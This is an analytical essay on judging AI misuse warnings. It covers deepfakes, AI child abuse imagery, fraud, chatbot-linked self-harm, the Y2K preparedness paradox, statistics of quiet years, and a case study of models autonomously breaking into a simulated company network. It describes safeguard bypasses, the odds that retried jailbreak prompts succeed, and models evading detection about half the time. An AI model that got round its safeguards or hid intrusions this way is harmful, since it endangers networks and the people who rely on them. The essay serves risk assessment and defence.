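Many of the AI-generated child sexual abuse images that the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) sees were made with powerful hardware and methods that take months to master, according to the IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*. But the same page also describes companion chatbot sites that generate criminal images alongside the chat, which members of the public reached by clicking on advertisements on mainstream social media.

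Chatbot-linked self-harm has no attacker, so any analysis that begins by naming one, as Kapoor and colleagues' method does, would miss it. People who searched only for misuse had little reason to look for it.

Quick reward seems to matter most for the sexual images. People in the survey Hedrih describes mostly said they made them to experiment with the technology or to show off, and shared them for fun. Only 12 per cent of those who made them and 20 per cent of those who shared them did it for money. Acting on these other motives takes no plan or accomplice and little patience, whereas someone who fakes a video to swing an election has to wait for the vote and may never know whether it worked.

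These four harms were chosen because they happened, so they can't test the pattern on their own. The loudly predicted harms are a fairer test. AI-assisted cyberattacks fit the pattern, since they pay quickly, use familiar methods and add up from many cases, and they rose in 2026. The misuse of GPT-3 also fits, since OpenAI found that people misused it more for spam than for the political disinformation the company had feared. Phishing doesn't fit, because it has every feature in the table, yet the early figures after ChatGPT showed no clear surge, probably because scammers could already write an email that worked. The features describe harms that many people are able and willing to commit, but the model still has to give them something they lacked, such as the ability to make a convincing nude of a classmate, which few people had before these tools existed.

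Nobody has measured on a single scale how much attention each of these harms received, so any ranking is rough. Election deepfakes clearly drew more alarm in 2019 and 2024 than their effects have justified so far, and sexual deepfakes drew less. Child abuse imagery and chatbot-linked deaths were widely reported by 2025. Grok's sexual deepfakes led several governments to open investigations within weeks, but this was more than six years after Deeptrace's count.

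### Whether many small cases make a mass harm

Imran Ahmed, who heads the Center for Countering Digital Hate, told Conger and colleagues that the Grok case was "industrial-scale abuse of women and girls." Abuse is no less harmful to each victim when the victims live in different towns. Governments apply the same reasoning to road deaths, which happen a few at a time but still justify seat-belt laws.

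There is also a reasonable case for reserving the term "mass harm" for sudden catastrophes. People who warn about engineered pandemics mean an event that could overwhelm hospitals and governments all at once, and 22,364 fraud complaints spread over a year do not do that. Totals also combine harms of very different severity, such as a bikini edit and the abuse of a child. A product with a billion users will produce a large total of almost anything, good or bad, so a total is hard to interpret without a rate and some account of the benefits.

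Harm that builds up case by case belongs in the record, because a warning of harm to many people comes true when many people suffer it, even separately. But a company can respond to this kind of harm after it starts, whereas it could not recall a released pathogen. When X restricted Grok, the number of sexualized images of women it posted fell, though Grok had already posted some 1.8 million before the first restriction took effect. That episode also weakens the distinction between case-by-case harm and a single disaster, because one company's product produced most of the harm in nine days.

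### Scores for the four warnings

| Question | Sexual deepfakes | Child abuse imagery | Fraud | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which model | Face-swapping tools of 2019 | Open image generators of 2023 | Voice and video tools of 2019 | Public chatbots of 2023 |
| Which user | Anyone with photographs of the target | People who seek such images | Scammers | Vulnerable people |
| What harm, how large | Many women harmed, and more over time (inferred) | Realistic images become common (partly inferred) | Businesses lose money; no size stated | More deaths like the Belgian one, perhaps hundreds or thousands |
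| By when | No date stated | "Very near future"; end of 2025 inferred | No date stated | No date stated; scored as of late 2026 |
| Under what safeguards | None stated | None that a maker can enforce | None stated | Those of the public chatbots |
| How likely | Already happening | "Likely" | Already starting | Expected, with "perhaps" for the number |
| Outcome | Borne out | Borne out in part | Came later with stronger models | Borne out in part |

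Deeptrace gets full credit because its count found thousands of videos made with 2019 tools, although the growth to millions of images required better tools. The Stanford and Thorn warning gets only partial credit because realistic AI images now turn up in the thousands but remain a tiny share of what the IWF confirms. Someone who takes "common" to mean "easy to find" could score it higher.

The last score is the most debatable. Marcus's narrower prediction, of a first chatbot-related death in 2023, came true, but it was worded loosely enough that it didn't require proof of the cause. His larger warning has come true to the extent that more families have blamed chatbots for a death, but the publicly known cases are far fewer than thousands. A reader who requires proof that the deaths would not have happened without the chatbot could score the larger warning "untested".

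## Explaining why a predicted harm did not come

A predicted harm can seem not to have happened because the warning was wrong, because precautions prevented the harm, because it is still to come, or because it happened and nobody noticed. People tend to choose the explanation that fits what they already thought of the warning. But each explanation would leave different evidence, so someone checking the warning can often rule out at least one.

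| Explanation | What one would expect to see | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The warning was wrong | No harm even where nobody took precautions; little uplift in controlled trials | Harm from unprotected models, or to unprotected people |
| Precautions worked | Harm where the precautions are missing, for example from open-weight models as capable as the protected ones | As little harm without the precautions as with them |
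| The harm is late | Early signs that grow, such as small cases, failed attempts and rising uplift | Stronger, cheaper models spread and the early signs stay flat |
| The harm went unseen | Victims turn up when someone searches in a new way | Thorough searches find nothing, and total counts of the harm stay level |

Open-weight models provide the most useful test of whether refusal training and account bans prevent a harm. If nothing else prevents it, the harm should begin soon after an open model matches the ability of closed models, allowing some time for people to learn to use it. If the harm doesn't begin, those safeguards were probably not the reason it hadn't happened earlier. Other precautions could still be the reason, since a software patch or a check on DNA orders protects against open models as well as closed ones.

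Bypasses of a closed model's safeguards provide a similar test. *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, an article in the business newsletter Stratechery, reports that someone apparently found a way past the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 shortly after its release in June 2026. Anthropic replied that the method had exposed only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could find without a bypass. If Anthropic was right, the episode is little evidence about what the safeguards were preventing. A bypass that thousands of criminals used for months would be much better evidence.

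Records of blocked attempts are limited evidence that blocking prevented harm. A company can count the accounts it banned, but it can't tell how many of their owners would have succeeded or went on to do the same thing with another model.

The explanation that a predicted harm is only late is the easiest to abuse, because the harm's continued absence can't refute it. Anyone who relies on it should give a new deadline and say which early signs should appear before then.

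More than one explanation can be true of the same warning. The year 2000 computer problem, usually called Y2K, probably involved all four.

### The year 2000 problem and the preparedness paradox

Programmers in the 1960s wrote years with two digits to save expensive storage, so a computer might read "00" as 1900. By the late 1990s, people feared that power grids, banks and air traffic control would all fail at midnight on 31 December 1999. Governments and companies spent perhaps $300 billion to $500 billion on repairs. Only scattered problems occurred, and many people decided the threat had been a hoax.

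This is the standard example of the preparedness paradox, in which successful precautions make the warning that prompted them look foolish. It is a good example mainly because the evidence is so mixed.

The case for the repairs rests on tests of real machines. Thomas (2017), in *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, lists many of them. He had led the consulting firm Deloitte's international Y2K work, so he was partly defending his own record. In mid-1998, a Swedish nuclear utility set its reactor's computers forward to 1 January 2000, and the reactor shut down. The carmaker Chrysler did the same at an assembly plant, and the security system would not let anyone in or out. Britain's Ministry of Defence found that its Rapier anti-aircraft missiles would not have fired. Engineers saw these failures or traced them to a particular piece of equipment, so nobody had to predict them.

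The best evidence for sceptics of the Y2K threat comes from places that did little to prepare. In *The Y2K scare*, Quiggin (2005) points to Italy, where the official Y2K body did not meet until February 1999. A British task force advised travellers to avoid Italy and Germany around the New Year, and the American and Australian governments planned to withdraw non-essential embassy staff from some unprepared countries. Yet Italy had no serious trouble, and neither did the small businesses and schools that had not fixed their computers. Quiggin, an Australian economist, had called the fears overblown in 1999, so he too was defending a position. But he applies the right test, because if repairs had prevented disaster, it should have struck where people had not made them.

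Defenders of the repairs reply that this comparison is flawed because software makers distributed their patches worldwide, so those who prepared also protected those who did not, according to The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax*. Thomas adds that better tools cut the cost of repairs from a dollar or two per line of code to a few pennies, which let latecomers catch up. He also cites an estimate that Italy spent $2.5 billion in 1999. That was about $97 per telephone line, compared with $195 in the United States, so Italy did take precautions.

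Quiggin had anticipated part of this. He argued that shared tools could not have saved Italy if, as people had warned, the danger lay in vast numbers of separate devices that someone had to check one by one. He also asked why Australia had not started late if doing so was so cheap. That is a good question about the cost of the response, but it doesn't show that the danger was imaginary. The countries could not all have waited, because the early starters paid to develop the tools.

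One part of the Y2K warning was wrong. The best evidence comes from the US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, which judged in *Y2K Aftermath* (2000) that the roughly $100 billion Americans spent on the problem had been necessary. The committee also reported that analysts had projected in late 1998 and early 1999 that 2 to 3 per cent of embedded chips, the small processors inside lifts and factory equipment, would fail. After tests in the last quarter of 1999, they expected 0.001 per cent. The first projection was at least 2,000 times too high. The estimate fell because tests measured a lower failure rate, not because chips had been repaired. The most frightening scenarios had depended on those chips, since nobody could have replaced them all in time.

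Some of the harm from the Y2K bug was also hidden. Companies had no reason to publicize their failures, and 32 countries, including Britain and Germany, told the official international centre that they had no incidents, although reliable news services had reported many. According to Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*, the committee's chairman, Senator Bob Bennett, said some people abroad had denied earlier problems out of embarrassment, and 15 per cent of small businesses in France had malfunctions.

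One error in Thomas's list took longer to find, and an assessment of the warning on 2 January 2000 would have missed it. Starting that month, a computer system in nine British hospitals miscalculated pregnant women's ages. More than 150 women got wrong results from screening for Down's syndrome, and some at high risk were told they needed no further tests. The error was found only because a health visitor in Yorkshire noticed an unusual number of babies with the condition.

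The warning about faults in large date-dependent systems was right, although the forecast of social collapse was wrong. Repairs prevented many of the failures, and some of the others went unnoticed or happened later. How much of the spending was necessary is still unknown. Writing 25 years later in *Y2K*, Quiggin observes that hardly anyone has changed their mind and that nobody did a serious evaluation. Governments could have learned a great deal by leaving a random sample of unimportant systems unrepaired and counting the failures.

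Quiggin's 2005 article also explains why such scares can grow without any dishonesty. An official who recommended fixing faults only as they appeared would have received little credit for being right and a lot of blame for being wrong. Recommending full repairs was safe either way, since everyone could attribute a quiet New Year to the repairs. People who warn about AI can likewise attribute an absence of harm to precautions, but that explanation shouldn't be accepted without evidence from somewhere that lacked those precautions.

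### Applying the tests to AI

The warning about GPT-2 was wrong about that model, because anyone could run the full version without safeguards for two years and the documented propaganda came from its successors. Forecasts that deepfakes would disrupt the 2024 national elections were also wrong, because AI fakes were just as scarce in countries where American laws did not apply. A small effect on votes could still have gone undetected.

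The claim that the chatbots of 2023 would give novices wide access to pandemic agents fails the same test, because OpenAI found no clear benefit even from a version that answered questions the public one refused. For later models, we can't yet tell from the evidence whether the warnings about biological risk were wrong, the safeguards worked, or the harm is late. The best chance to find out will come once open-weight models have matched those later models for a few years.

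AI-assisted cyberattacks rose several months after the warnings of spring 2026, later than predicted. Attackers used cheap open models and resold access, as we would expect if safeguards had held some of them back, though low prices would also explain it. It is too early to count the absence of a catastrophic attack as a failed prediction.

Some predicted harms may have happened without being noticed. People who were watching elections missed sexual deepfakes, which researchers found as soon as they counted videos and surveyed victims. Some voice-cloning fraud came later than predicted, and some may still be undetected. Suicides among chatbot users could also have risen, or trust in genuine footage could have fallen, without anyone noticing, because nobody has run the studies that would detect it. This explanation calls for caution, because a new way of searching can also seem to find harm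 that isn't there. AI-made child abuse imagery did appear, but the American tip-line figures for it were inflated.

### How much a few quiet years prove

Suppose one person thinks a disaster has a 5 per cent chance of happening each year, and another thinks the chance is 0.1 per cent. Three years then pass without the disaster, as both expected. The first person's estimate implies about an 86 per cent chance of that (0.95³), and the second's implies a 99.7 per cent chance (0.999³).

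Someone who initially thought the two views equally likely can update by comparing the probability of three quiet years under each. Their belief in the 5 per cent view becomes 0.857 ÷ (0.857 + 0.997), or 46 per cent, which is only slightly below the 50 per cent they started with.

A more alarming view does much worse:

| Yearly risk on the alarming view | Chance of three quiet years | Belief in that view afterwards, from even odds against the 0.1% view |
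|---|---|---|
| 5% | 86% | 46% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 11% |

Three years without a disaster should greatly weaken the belief that disaster is as likely as not each year. It would take about 41 such years to weaken belief in a 5 per cent annual chance by as much. Critics and defenders of a warning can therefore both feel confirmed by the same uneventful record. They often haven't established which probability the warning implied.

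Even the most worried experts do not necessarily think the probability of harm in a given year is high. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median expert put the risk of a major human-caused epidemic at 1.5 per cent a year even after a strong AI milestone. At that rate, the chance of three years without such an epidemic is about 96 per cent.

When an event has not been observed, statisticians can estimate the upper limit on its rate with a shortcut called the rule of three. If an event happens at a steady average rate of *r* per year, the chance of seeing none in *t* years is *e*^(−*rt*), which falls to 5 per cent when *rt* is about 3. So after *t* years with no events, one can rule out, at 95 per cent confidence, only rates above about 3/*t*.

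There was no publicly known biological attack that used a chatbot in the roughly three and a half years between the MIT exercise of June 2023 and December 2026. At 95 per cent confidence, this rules out only rates above about 0.86 attacks a year, or six every seven years, and hardly anyone predicted that many. Even at an average of one attack every two years, there would have been a 17 per cent chance of seeing none in this period. Ruling out a rate above 0.05 a year with the same confidence would take 60 years without an attack.

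The same rule supports Quiggin's reasoning about Y2K. The consulting firm Gartner had estimated that 35 per cent of failures would occur during 1999, which implied nearly twice as many afterwards. Quiggin saw no failures of critical systems in 1999 and concluded that the best estimate for 2000 was also zero. By the rule of three, the expected number for 1999 could still have been as high as three, which would imply up to five or six in 2000. That many failures would have been a nuisance, not a collapse. But the calculation assumes that systems fail independently, while the people who feared a collapse thought that one failure would set off others.

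A steady rate is a doubtful assumption for AI as well, because the models keep improving. If the risk doubles every year and the first year carries one unit, the next three carry two, four and eight. The first three years add up to seven units, less than the fourth year's eight. With doubling, each year carries more risk than all the earlier years combined, so the years without harm so far always cover less than half of the risk up to the end of the next year.

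If the yearly risk of mass harm starts at 1 per cent and doubles each year, the chance of three years without such harm is 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.96, or 93 per cent. Someone who first thought this view and a constant yearly risk of 0.1 per cent equally likely would still give the doubling view 48 per cent after those three years. The same three years would be stronger evidence against the doubling view if the risk started at 10 per cent. They would cut belief in it to 30 per cent, and a fourth year without mass harm would cut it to 8 per cent. People who say the danger is growing should therefore state the starting risk.

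Nobody has measured whether the risk from any kind of AI misuse doubles every year. Test scores have at times risen roughly that fast, but the laboratory trial with novices suggests that risk can change at a very different rate from scores.

All of these calculations assume that someone would notice the event. They also describe conditions at the time, including whatever safeguards people had in place.

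### The argument from repeated alarms

Many critics of AI warnings focus less on any single harm than on who keeps issuing the warnings. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 two months after announcing that it would withhold Mythos Preview. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, Marcus pointed out that Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, who are now at Anthropic, had helped write OpenAI's GPT-2 announcement in 2019. In his view, they had been repeating the same pattern for seven years: "scare, hype, release." He also noted that Anthropic's valuation had jumped after the Mythos announcement.

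The argument is stronger than a complaint about one failed prediction because the same people had made a similar claim about the same kind of technology, that claim did not come true for the model in question, and they profit if others believe them. A company that says its model is too powerful for the public is also telling customers and investors that the model is very powerful.

A company's warning can be weaker evidence of danger if the company profits from giving it. Suppose an outsider initially thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a new model is dangerous. If the company warns about 90 per cent of its dangerous models and 30 per cent of its harmless ones, a warning should raise the outsider's estimate to 25 per cent. If the publicity is so valuable that the company also warns about 90 per cent of its harmless models, a warning provides no evidence of danger, and the estimate should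 stay at 10 per cent.

Even then, the estimate does not fall below 10 per cent. A company that would warn about any model has given outsiders no reason to think a particular one is safe. They have to rely on other evidence, as they would if the company had said nothing.

A commenter on the blog Astral Codex Ten offered a similar rule of thumb, that most threats promoted by people who gain from being believed never materialize. The commenter compared these people to a salesman who frightens a household and then offers it a lightning rod.

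Stratechery describes how well safety suits Anthropic's business. The company cited safety as its reason for keeping all Fable 5 conversations for 30 days, including those of business customers whose data it had previously promised not to retain, and such data would be valuable for training. It also planned to secretly weaken the model when people used it to develop competing AI models, though it dropped the secrecy after criticism. The article still argues that Anthropic's leaders sincerely believe what they say, and it accepts that the cautious release of Mythos was justified. Their sincerity is in one respect more worrying than dishonesty would be, because sincere people with a strong interest in a conclusion may not notice how low their standard of evidence has become.

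Kayser-Bril (2026) argues in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* that AI companies protect themselves by flooding the debate with possible future risks, whereas cigarette companies in the 1950s resisted regulation by calling for more research. His argument applies better to forecasts about systems far in the future than to warnings about a model that already exists, because a warning about an existing product invites regulators to act against that product.

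In June 2026, soon after the release of Fable 5, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To comply, Anthropic disabled both models for every customer. A reputation for danger can evidently hurt a company as well as help it. Anthropic disputed the order, and Stratechery asks why a company would fight a government for doing what the company had seemed to want.

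Cyberattacks have the longest record of failed alarms. In October 2026 Axios reported that AI companies were rehearsing for the day after a catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet or even power and water. Lawson (2026) replied in *The Day After 2* that this "failed script" had recurred in American cybersecurity policy for thirty years. In his account, people who follow the script treat disaster as inevitable and assume that the public will panic, and journalists then treat serious people's worry as evidence that it is justified.

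Thirty years is a much better sample than two company announcements. If no such catastrophe occurred in that time, the rule of three puts the average rate below about one every ten years, with 95% confidence, for the attackers and tools of the period. According to Lawson, the companies expected one within six to twelve months. The record is a good reason to doubt a forecast like that if it comes without new evidence. It is a poorer guide to what would happen if AI gave many more people the skills of the best attackers, because the past rate would no longer apply.

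### Replies to the argument

In a 2024 essay on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander objected to the common argument that an old false alarm, such as overpopulation or the fear of coffee, is a reason not to worry about AI. He replied that people have also worried too little about dangers such as tobacco, leaded petrol and global warming. He argued that old false alarms support the argument only if someone can show that they are more common than neglected dangers, and he doubted that anyone had shown this or could.

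Alexander also argued that someone who goes looking for a false alarm will always find one, so the listener learns nothing new from hearing it. An example drawn at random from all past warnings would be slight evidence. He admitted that his own side makes the same mistake. The AI researcher Stuart Russell likes to recall that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear chain reactions less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out how to produce one, but this doesn't make superintelligent AI any more likely.

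This rebuts the coffee comparison but not Marcus's argument. His two cases share their speakers, technology and commercial setting, so the first is more relevant to the second than coffee is to either. His argument is weak because it rests on only two cases, both of which he chose. A fair sample would include everything these people have warned about, including Amodei's 2023 Senate testimony, which was largely accurate about how much biology later models would know.

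Another reply is that many of the warnings people now laugh at came true. In *The doomers were right*, the blogger algon33 points out that machines did put textile workers out of work and that revolutionaries did meet in coffee houses, but concedes that the predicted ruin was exaggerated and that the benefits were usually larger. Under the six labels, most of these warnings would be "borne out in part" at best. Several of the AI warnings were also right about the direction of change but wrong about its size, or gave no size. This defends the people who gave the warnings, but not anyone who acted on the size they implied.

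Marcus also judged the Mythos warning very early, writing two months after the announcement that the world had not ended. By the rule of three, two months without a disaster rule out only rates above 18 disasters a year, at 95% confidence. By 11 August, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed hacks that their AI systems carried out autonomously, according to ABC News' *'A concern to all': Should you worry about autonomous AI hacks?* (2026). The rise in AI-assisted attacks by criminals began the next month.

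In October Marcus published his own article, headlined with the claim that US banks were "taking hits from AI agents". Lawson (2026) used it in *The Rhetoric of AI Panic* as a case study in how writers blur fact and speculation to raise fear. Marcus can consistently object to a company's hype and still think AI agents are dangerous. But his article counts slightly against the idea that alarms come mainly from people with models to sell.

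"Scare, hype, release" also describes what an honest company would do. A company that found its model dangerous might well announce the danger, give defenders a head start, add safeguards and then release the model. Outsiders can't distinguish this from marketing by the sequence of announcements. What people did with the models is better evidence. OpenAI released GPT-2 in full without safeguards, and little happened. Anthropic never released Mythos without safeguards, so Mythos hasn't had the same test.

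Company warnings also often sound exaggerated at first because many are about progress that outsiders can't yet see. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) points out that the big companies work with new models weeks before the public sees them and have early training data on later ones months in advance. This is a fair answer to someone who tries an older chatbot and doubts the warnings. Outsiders still have to take the company's claim on trust, though usually not for long, and a company whose models keep turning out less capable than it said should lose that trust quickly.

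Whether a group had a commercial interest does not seem to predict very well whether its warning came true. Deeptrace sold tools for detecting deepfakes, and its warning about sexual deepfakes came true. BlackBerry sold security products, and its survey's prediction came true, though it was almost bound to. The World Economic Forum and the MIT students had no AI models to sell, and their more dramatic claims did not come true. Four cases can't establish a rate, but they show that knowing who profits from a warning cannot replace looking at the evidence for it.

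### Which warnings the argument weakens

The argument from repeated alarms is strongest against warnings that rest on the speaker's word. When Amodei offered to brief senators privately on his company's biological research, outsiders had little to go on except his reputation, so it was relevant. His reputation mattered much less for the Mythos announcement's claim about software flaws, because the developers of the affected software could confirm the flaws themselves, even if they did not trust him.

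A failed prediction also weakens later warnings that assume the same step from capability to harm. People predicted that fluent machine-written text would produce a flood of effective propaganda, then found that propagandists lacked readers rather than text. Propagandists with a model that writes better still face that obstacle. But GPT-2's harmlessness is hardly evidence about whether a later model can break into a bank, because the attacker faces different obstacles. It is relevant only to the credibility of people who warned about both.

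Predictions that disaster is both likely and imminent also lose considerable credibility with each year that passes without one. This applies to the bolder claims about the 2024 elections, and it will apply to the prediction of a cyber catastrophe if none has happened by autumn 2027.

The argument has little force against warnings of rare disasters. Someone who gives an engineered epidemic a 1 per cent chance each year expects to warn of one for decades without seeing it, and during that time their record will look the same as that of someone who is wrong. The argument also doesn't apply to reports of harm already under way, such as Deeptrace's count, because a checker can look for the victims.

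## Judging a new warning

People have to decide what to do about a new warning long before anyone can tell whether it was right. The older cases suggest nine steps for making that decision, and a common mistake at each.

| Step | Usual mistake |
|---|---|
| 1. Write the claim in checkable form | Treating a test result as a prediction of harm |
| 2. Ask how closely the test resembles real use | Quoting the best run and leaving out the conditions |
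| 3. Find out who can get the model now, and when open-weight models will match it | Assuming that everyone has it already, or that criminals never will |
| 4. Name the remaining obstacles | Stopping at the one that fell |
| 5. Ask who wants to do it | Assuming that anyone who can do harm will |
| 6. Check what defenders gain | Counting only the attackers' gains |
| 7. Weigh the speaker's interests and past accuracy | Letting either one replace the evidence |
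| 8. Set the probability that justifies acting | Waiting until the harm is more likely than not |
| 9. Fix a date to look back | Leaving the deadline open |

On 1 December 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests advanced models, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. The two OpenAI models broke into Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated company network, without human help in every run that finished. The report is a good exercise because nobody knows yet how it will turn out.

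### Writing the claim down

AISI's result is a claim about capability, while the claim about harm came from the NCSC, Britain's cyber security agency, which responded the same day with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, the NCSC thought it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some British company networks, particularly those that do not meet two official security standards. It added that the test was not "proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation today".

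That statement is careful but hard to score. "A proportion" could mean one network in a hundred or half of them. "Possible – perhaps likely" isn't on the probability scale the NCSC uses in its formal assessments, so it doesn't correspond to a number.

The NCSC's forecasts to 2028 are firmer. *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* covers that period, and the NCSC's annual review, published on 3 November, includes some of the main judgements. One is that a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure, using AI-powered malware, is highly likely by 2028. "By 2028" could mean the start or the end of that year. The Straits Times' *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* (2026) reads it as within two years, so the end of 2028 is a fair deadline, if slightly generous.

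| Question | Company networks | Critical infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
| Which model | GPT-6.2 Astra and others as capable | Any AI that attackers can get by then |
| Which user | Anyone who has such a model without safeguards (inferred) | Ransomware groups (inferred) |
| What harm, how large | Break-ins at "a proportion" of British networks | One ransomware attack with AI-powered malware; no loss stated |
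| By when | No date stated; end of 2027 inferred | "By 2028"; end of that year inferred |
| Under what safeguards | None, as in the test | None stated |
| How likely | "Possible – perhaps likely" | "Highly likely", or about 80–90% |
| Outcome | Untested | Untested |

The inferred date in the first column is the end of the year in which the NCSC expects open-weight models to catch up. The second column is partly a forecast, because the attackers may use a model that nobody has built yet.

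### How closely the test resembles an attack

GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts. The slightly older GPT-6 Astra did so on all 11 that finished, and a technical fault ended its twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, failed every time. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The five hours in the headline are from the fastest run, which took about a third of the median time and cost about $50. Some coverage also contrasted those five hours with the five months AISI had spent on Zero Energy, but AISI spent those months building the test, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out.

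Twelve successes in twelve runs are good evidence that the model reliably succeeds on this network. If its true success rate there were below about 78 per cent, it would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of succeeding every time. But all twelve runs attacked the same network, and a sample of one network is little evidence about what share of other networks the model could compromise.

The test conditions matter more than the count. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. Zero Energy had automated defences, but no security team was watching or responding, so the test could not show whether a model would escape notice or do damage on a live network. Zero Energy was also smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users. AISI also gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than it intended. They had no passwords, but they were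 effectively in the position of an intruder who already had a foothold.

The mistake also affects how much the test supports OpenAI's rating. OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top level on its own scale. The rating is a claim about what the model can do, and a model can qualify in two ways. It can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from start to finish, given only a general goal. AISI said its results support the rating, particularly on the second criterion. The results show that the models could do most of such an attack, but a model that begins with a foothold has skipped some of the early steps. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version, which should settle the matter.

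In a second evaluation, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular found that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. This is compatible with AISI's result if Irregular's standard for "hardened" was stricter. Irregular also tested evasion, which AISI's test left out. GPT-6 Astra, which had solved Zero Energy, avoided detection 52 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which had failed to solve it, did so 51 per cent of the time.

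Real networks can also be easier to attack than the test, because plenty of companies neglect many of the good security practices that Zero Energy follows. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations over the summer, mostly by basic means. AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". That is right about the models' abilities on a network like the one in the test, but not about the danger as a whole, because a guarded network might have stopped them.

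### Who can get the model, and when

Few people can use the model that AISI tested. According to Thesis9, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter limits on risky hacking help and offers a more permissive version only to approved security professionals, whom it still monitors. OpenAI also reports that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in tests of attempts to bypass its safeguards, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

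That is a large improvement, but it doesn't mean that the safeguards stop 91.5 per cent of attackers, because someone who fails can rephrase the request. If each try had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, an attacker who tried ten times would have a 59 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. But a long attack needs many answers, and repeated suspicious requests give OpenAI more chances to notice and ban the account.

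The safeguards on a hosted model lose much of their value once an open-weight model can do the same work. Estimates of how long that takes depend on which ability is measured. In October, the research group Epoch AI listed a gap of six to seven months in hacking ability on its page *Open-weight models*. It puts the average gap in general ability since January at four months. AISI had earlier measured a hacking gap of four to seven months in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

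Adding each gap to GPT-6.2 Astra's release in mid-November gives a rough date for an open-weight equal:

| Estimate | What it measures | Gap | Open-weight equal in 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General ability | 4 months | Mid-March |
| AISI | Hacking | 4–7 months | Mid-March to mid-June |
| Epoch AI | Hacking | 6–7 months | Mid-May to mid-June |

The estimates for hacking apply here, and using the figure for general ability instead would put the danger up to three months too early. The NCSC says comparable ability will probably reach open models during 2027, which fits all three estimates and allows for delay. It could also arrive earlier than the dates in the table, because GPT-6 Astra came out before GPT-6.2 and also solved the test. But the gaps are averages over past models, and open-weight developers may need longer to match an unusually large jump.

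When an open-weight model of equal capability arrives, it will probably refuse few requests. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes an evaluation by the non-profit SaferAI in which the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking tasks it was given.

### Obstacles, motives and defences

KBY Technologies concluded from the $168 median that price is unlikely to stop a motivated attacker. That is probably true, since a criminal with $1 million could pay for nearly 6,000 such runs. But the figure doesn't include getting the first foothold, and breaking in is only part of a profitable crime. The attacker still has to avoid detection, find something worth stealing or locking, get around the victim's backups and collect the money without being caught. The NCSC thinks attacks like those in the test would probably be detectable,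 but detection helps only if someone responds in time.

A lack of motive is a much smaller obstacle to cyberattacks than to the use of biological weapons. Computer Weekly reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) managed 200 incidents affecting the country's critical infrastructure and its suppliers in the first five months of 2026. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said that hostile states were behind three-quarters of the attacks on that infrastructure over the past year. Some states are willing to do serious damage. *NCSC annual review* (Constantin, 2026) recounts that Britain and the EU blamed Russia's security service for a December 2025 attack on Poland's power grid, which could have cut off power to 500,000 people if it had worked.

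However, a state that wants to spy on a power company may not want to black out a city, and a state that could cause a blackout may hold back for fear of retaliation. Criminals carry out most ransomware attacks, so the share of attacks that come from states is little help in judging the NCSC's ransomware forecast. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC judges that AI is unlikely to change what hostile groups want but highly likely to make them faster and more efficient. If so, the most likely result is more of the crimes and spying that already happen, as in the autumn of 2026.

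Defenders can use the same models to find weaknesses in their own networks, and approved professionals can already get the permissive version. But Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argued in September that attackers gain more because defenders cannot yet use AI as freely. This is plausible, since a mistake by an automated defence system can shut down the company it is protecting, while an attacker loses little from a failed attempt.

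Published fixes can also help attackers, because they show where the flaws were. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, had turned fixes for six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks before the fixes reached users, at roughly $1,000 per release. Finding more flaws therefore helps defenders only if they can get the fixes to users quickly. The NCSC now wants organizations to install fixes within hours, take systems off the internet if they don't need to be there, and retire old systems that nobody can maintain.

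### Who is speaking

AISI has no model to sell, but its testing matters more when people think models are dangerous. The NCSC advised on the design of Zero Energy, so its opinion is not fully independent. A government body tested OpenAI's model and reached a view similar to the company's, which weakens the familiar charge that OpenAI's rating is hype. These interests are a reason to look for replication, particularly on networks that AISI did not build.

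AISI's recent mistakes have been to underestimate AI progress. It expected Zero Energy to stay difficult for some time, and this year it has repeatedly had to raise its forecasts of models' hacking ability. AISI is therefore unlikely to be habitually exaggerating what models can do. This isn't evidence of how well it judges harm, which it has said much less about.

The NCSC's earlier forecasts were right about the direction of change but seldom estimated its size, and its new warning doesn't either. The agency's past accuracy is therefore a good reason to believe that AI will make attacks more common, but not to assume any particular amount of damage.

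### The probability that justifies acting

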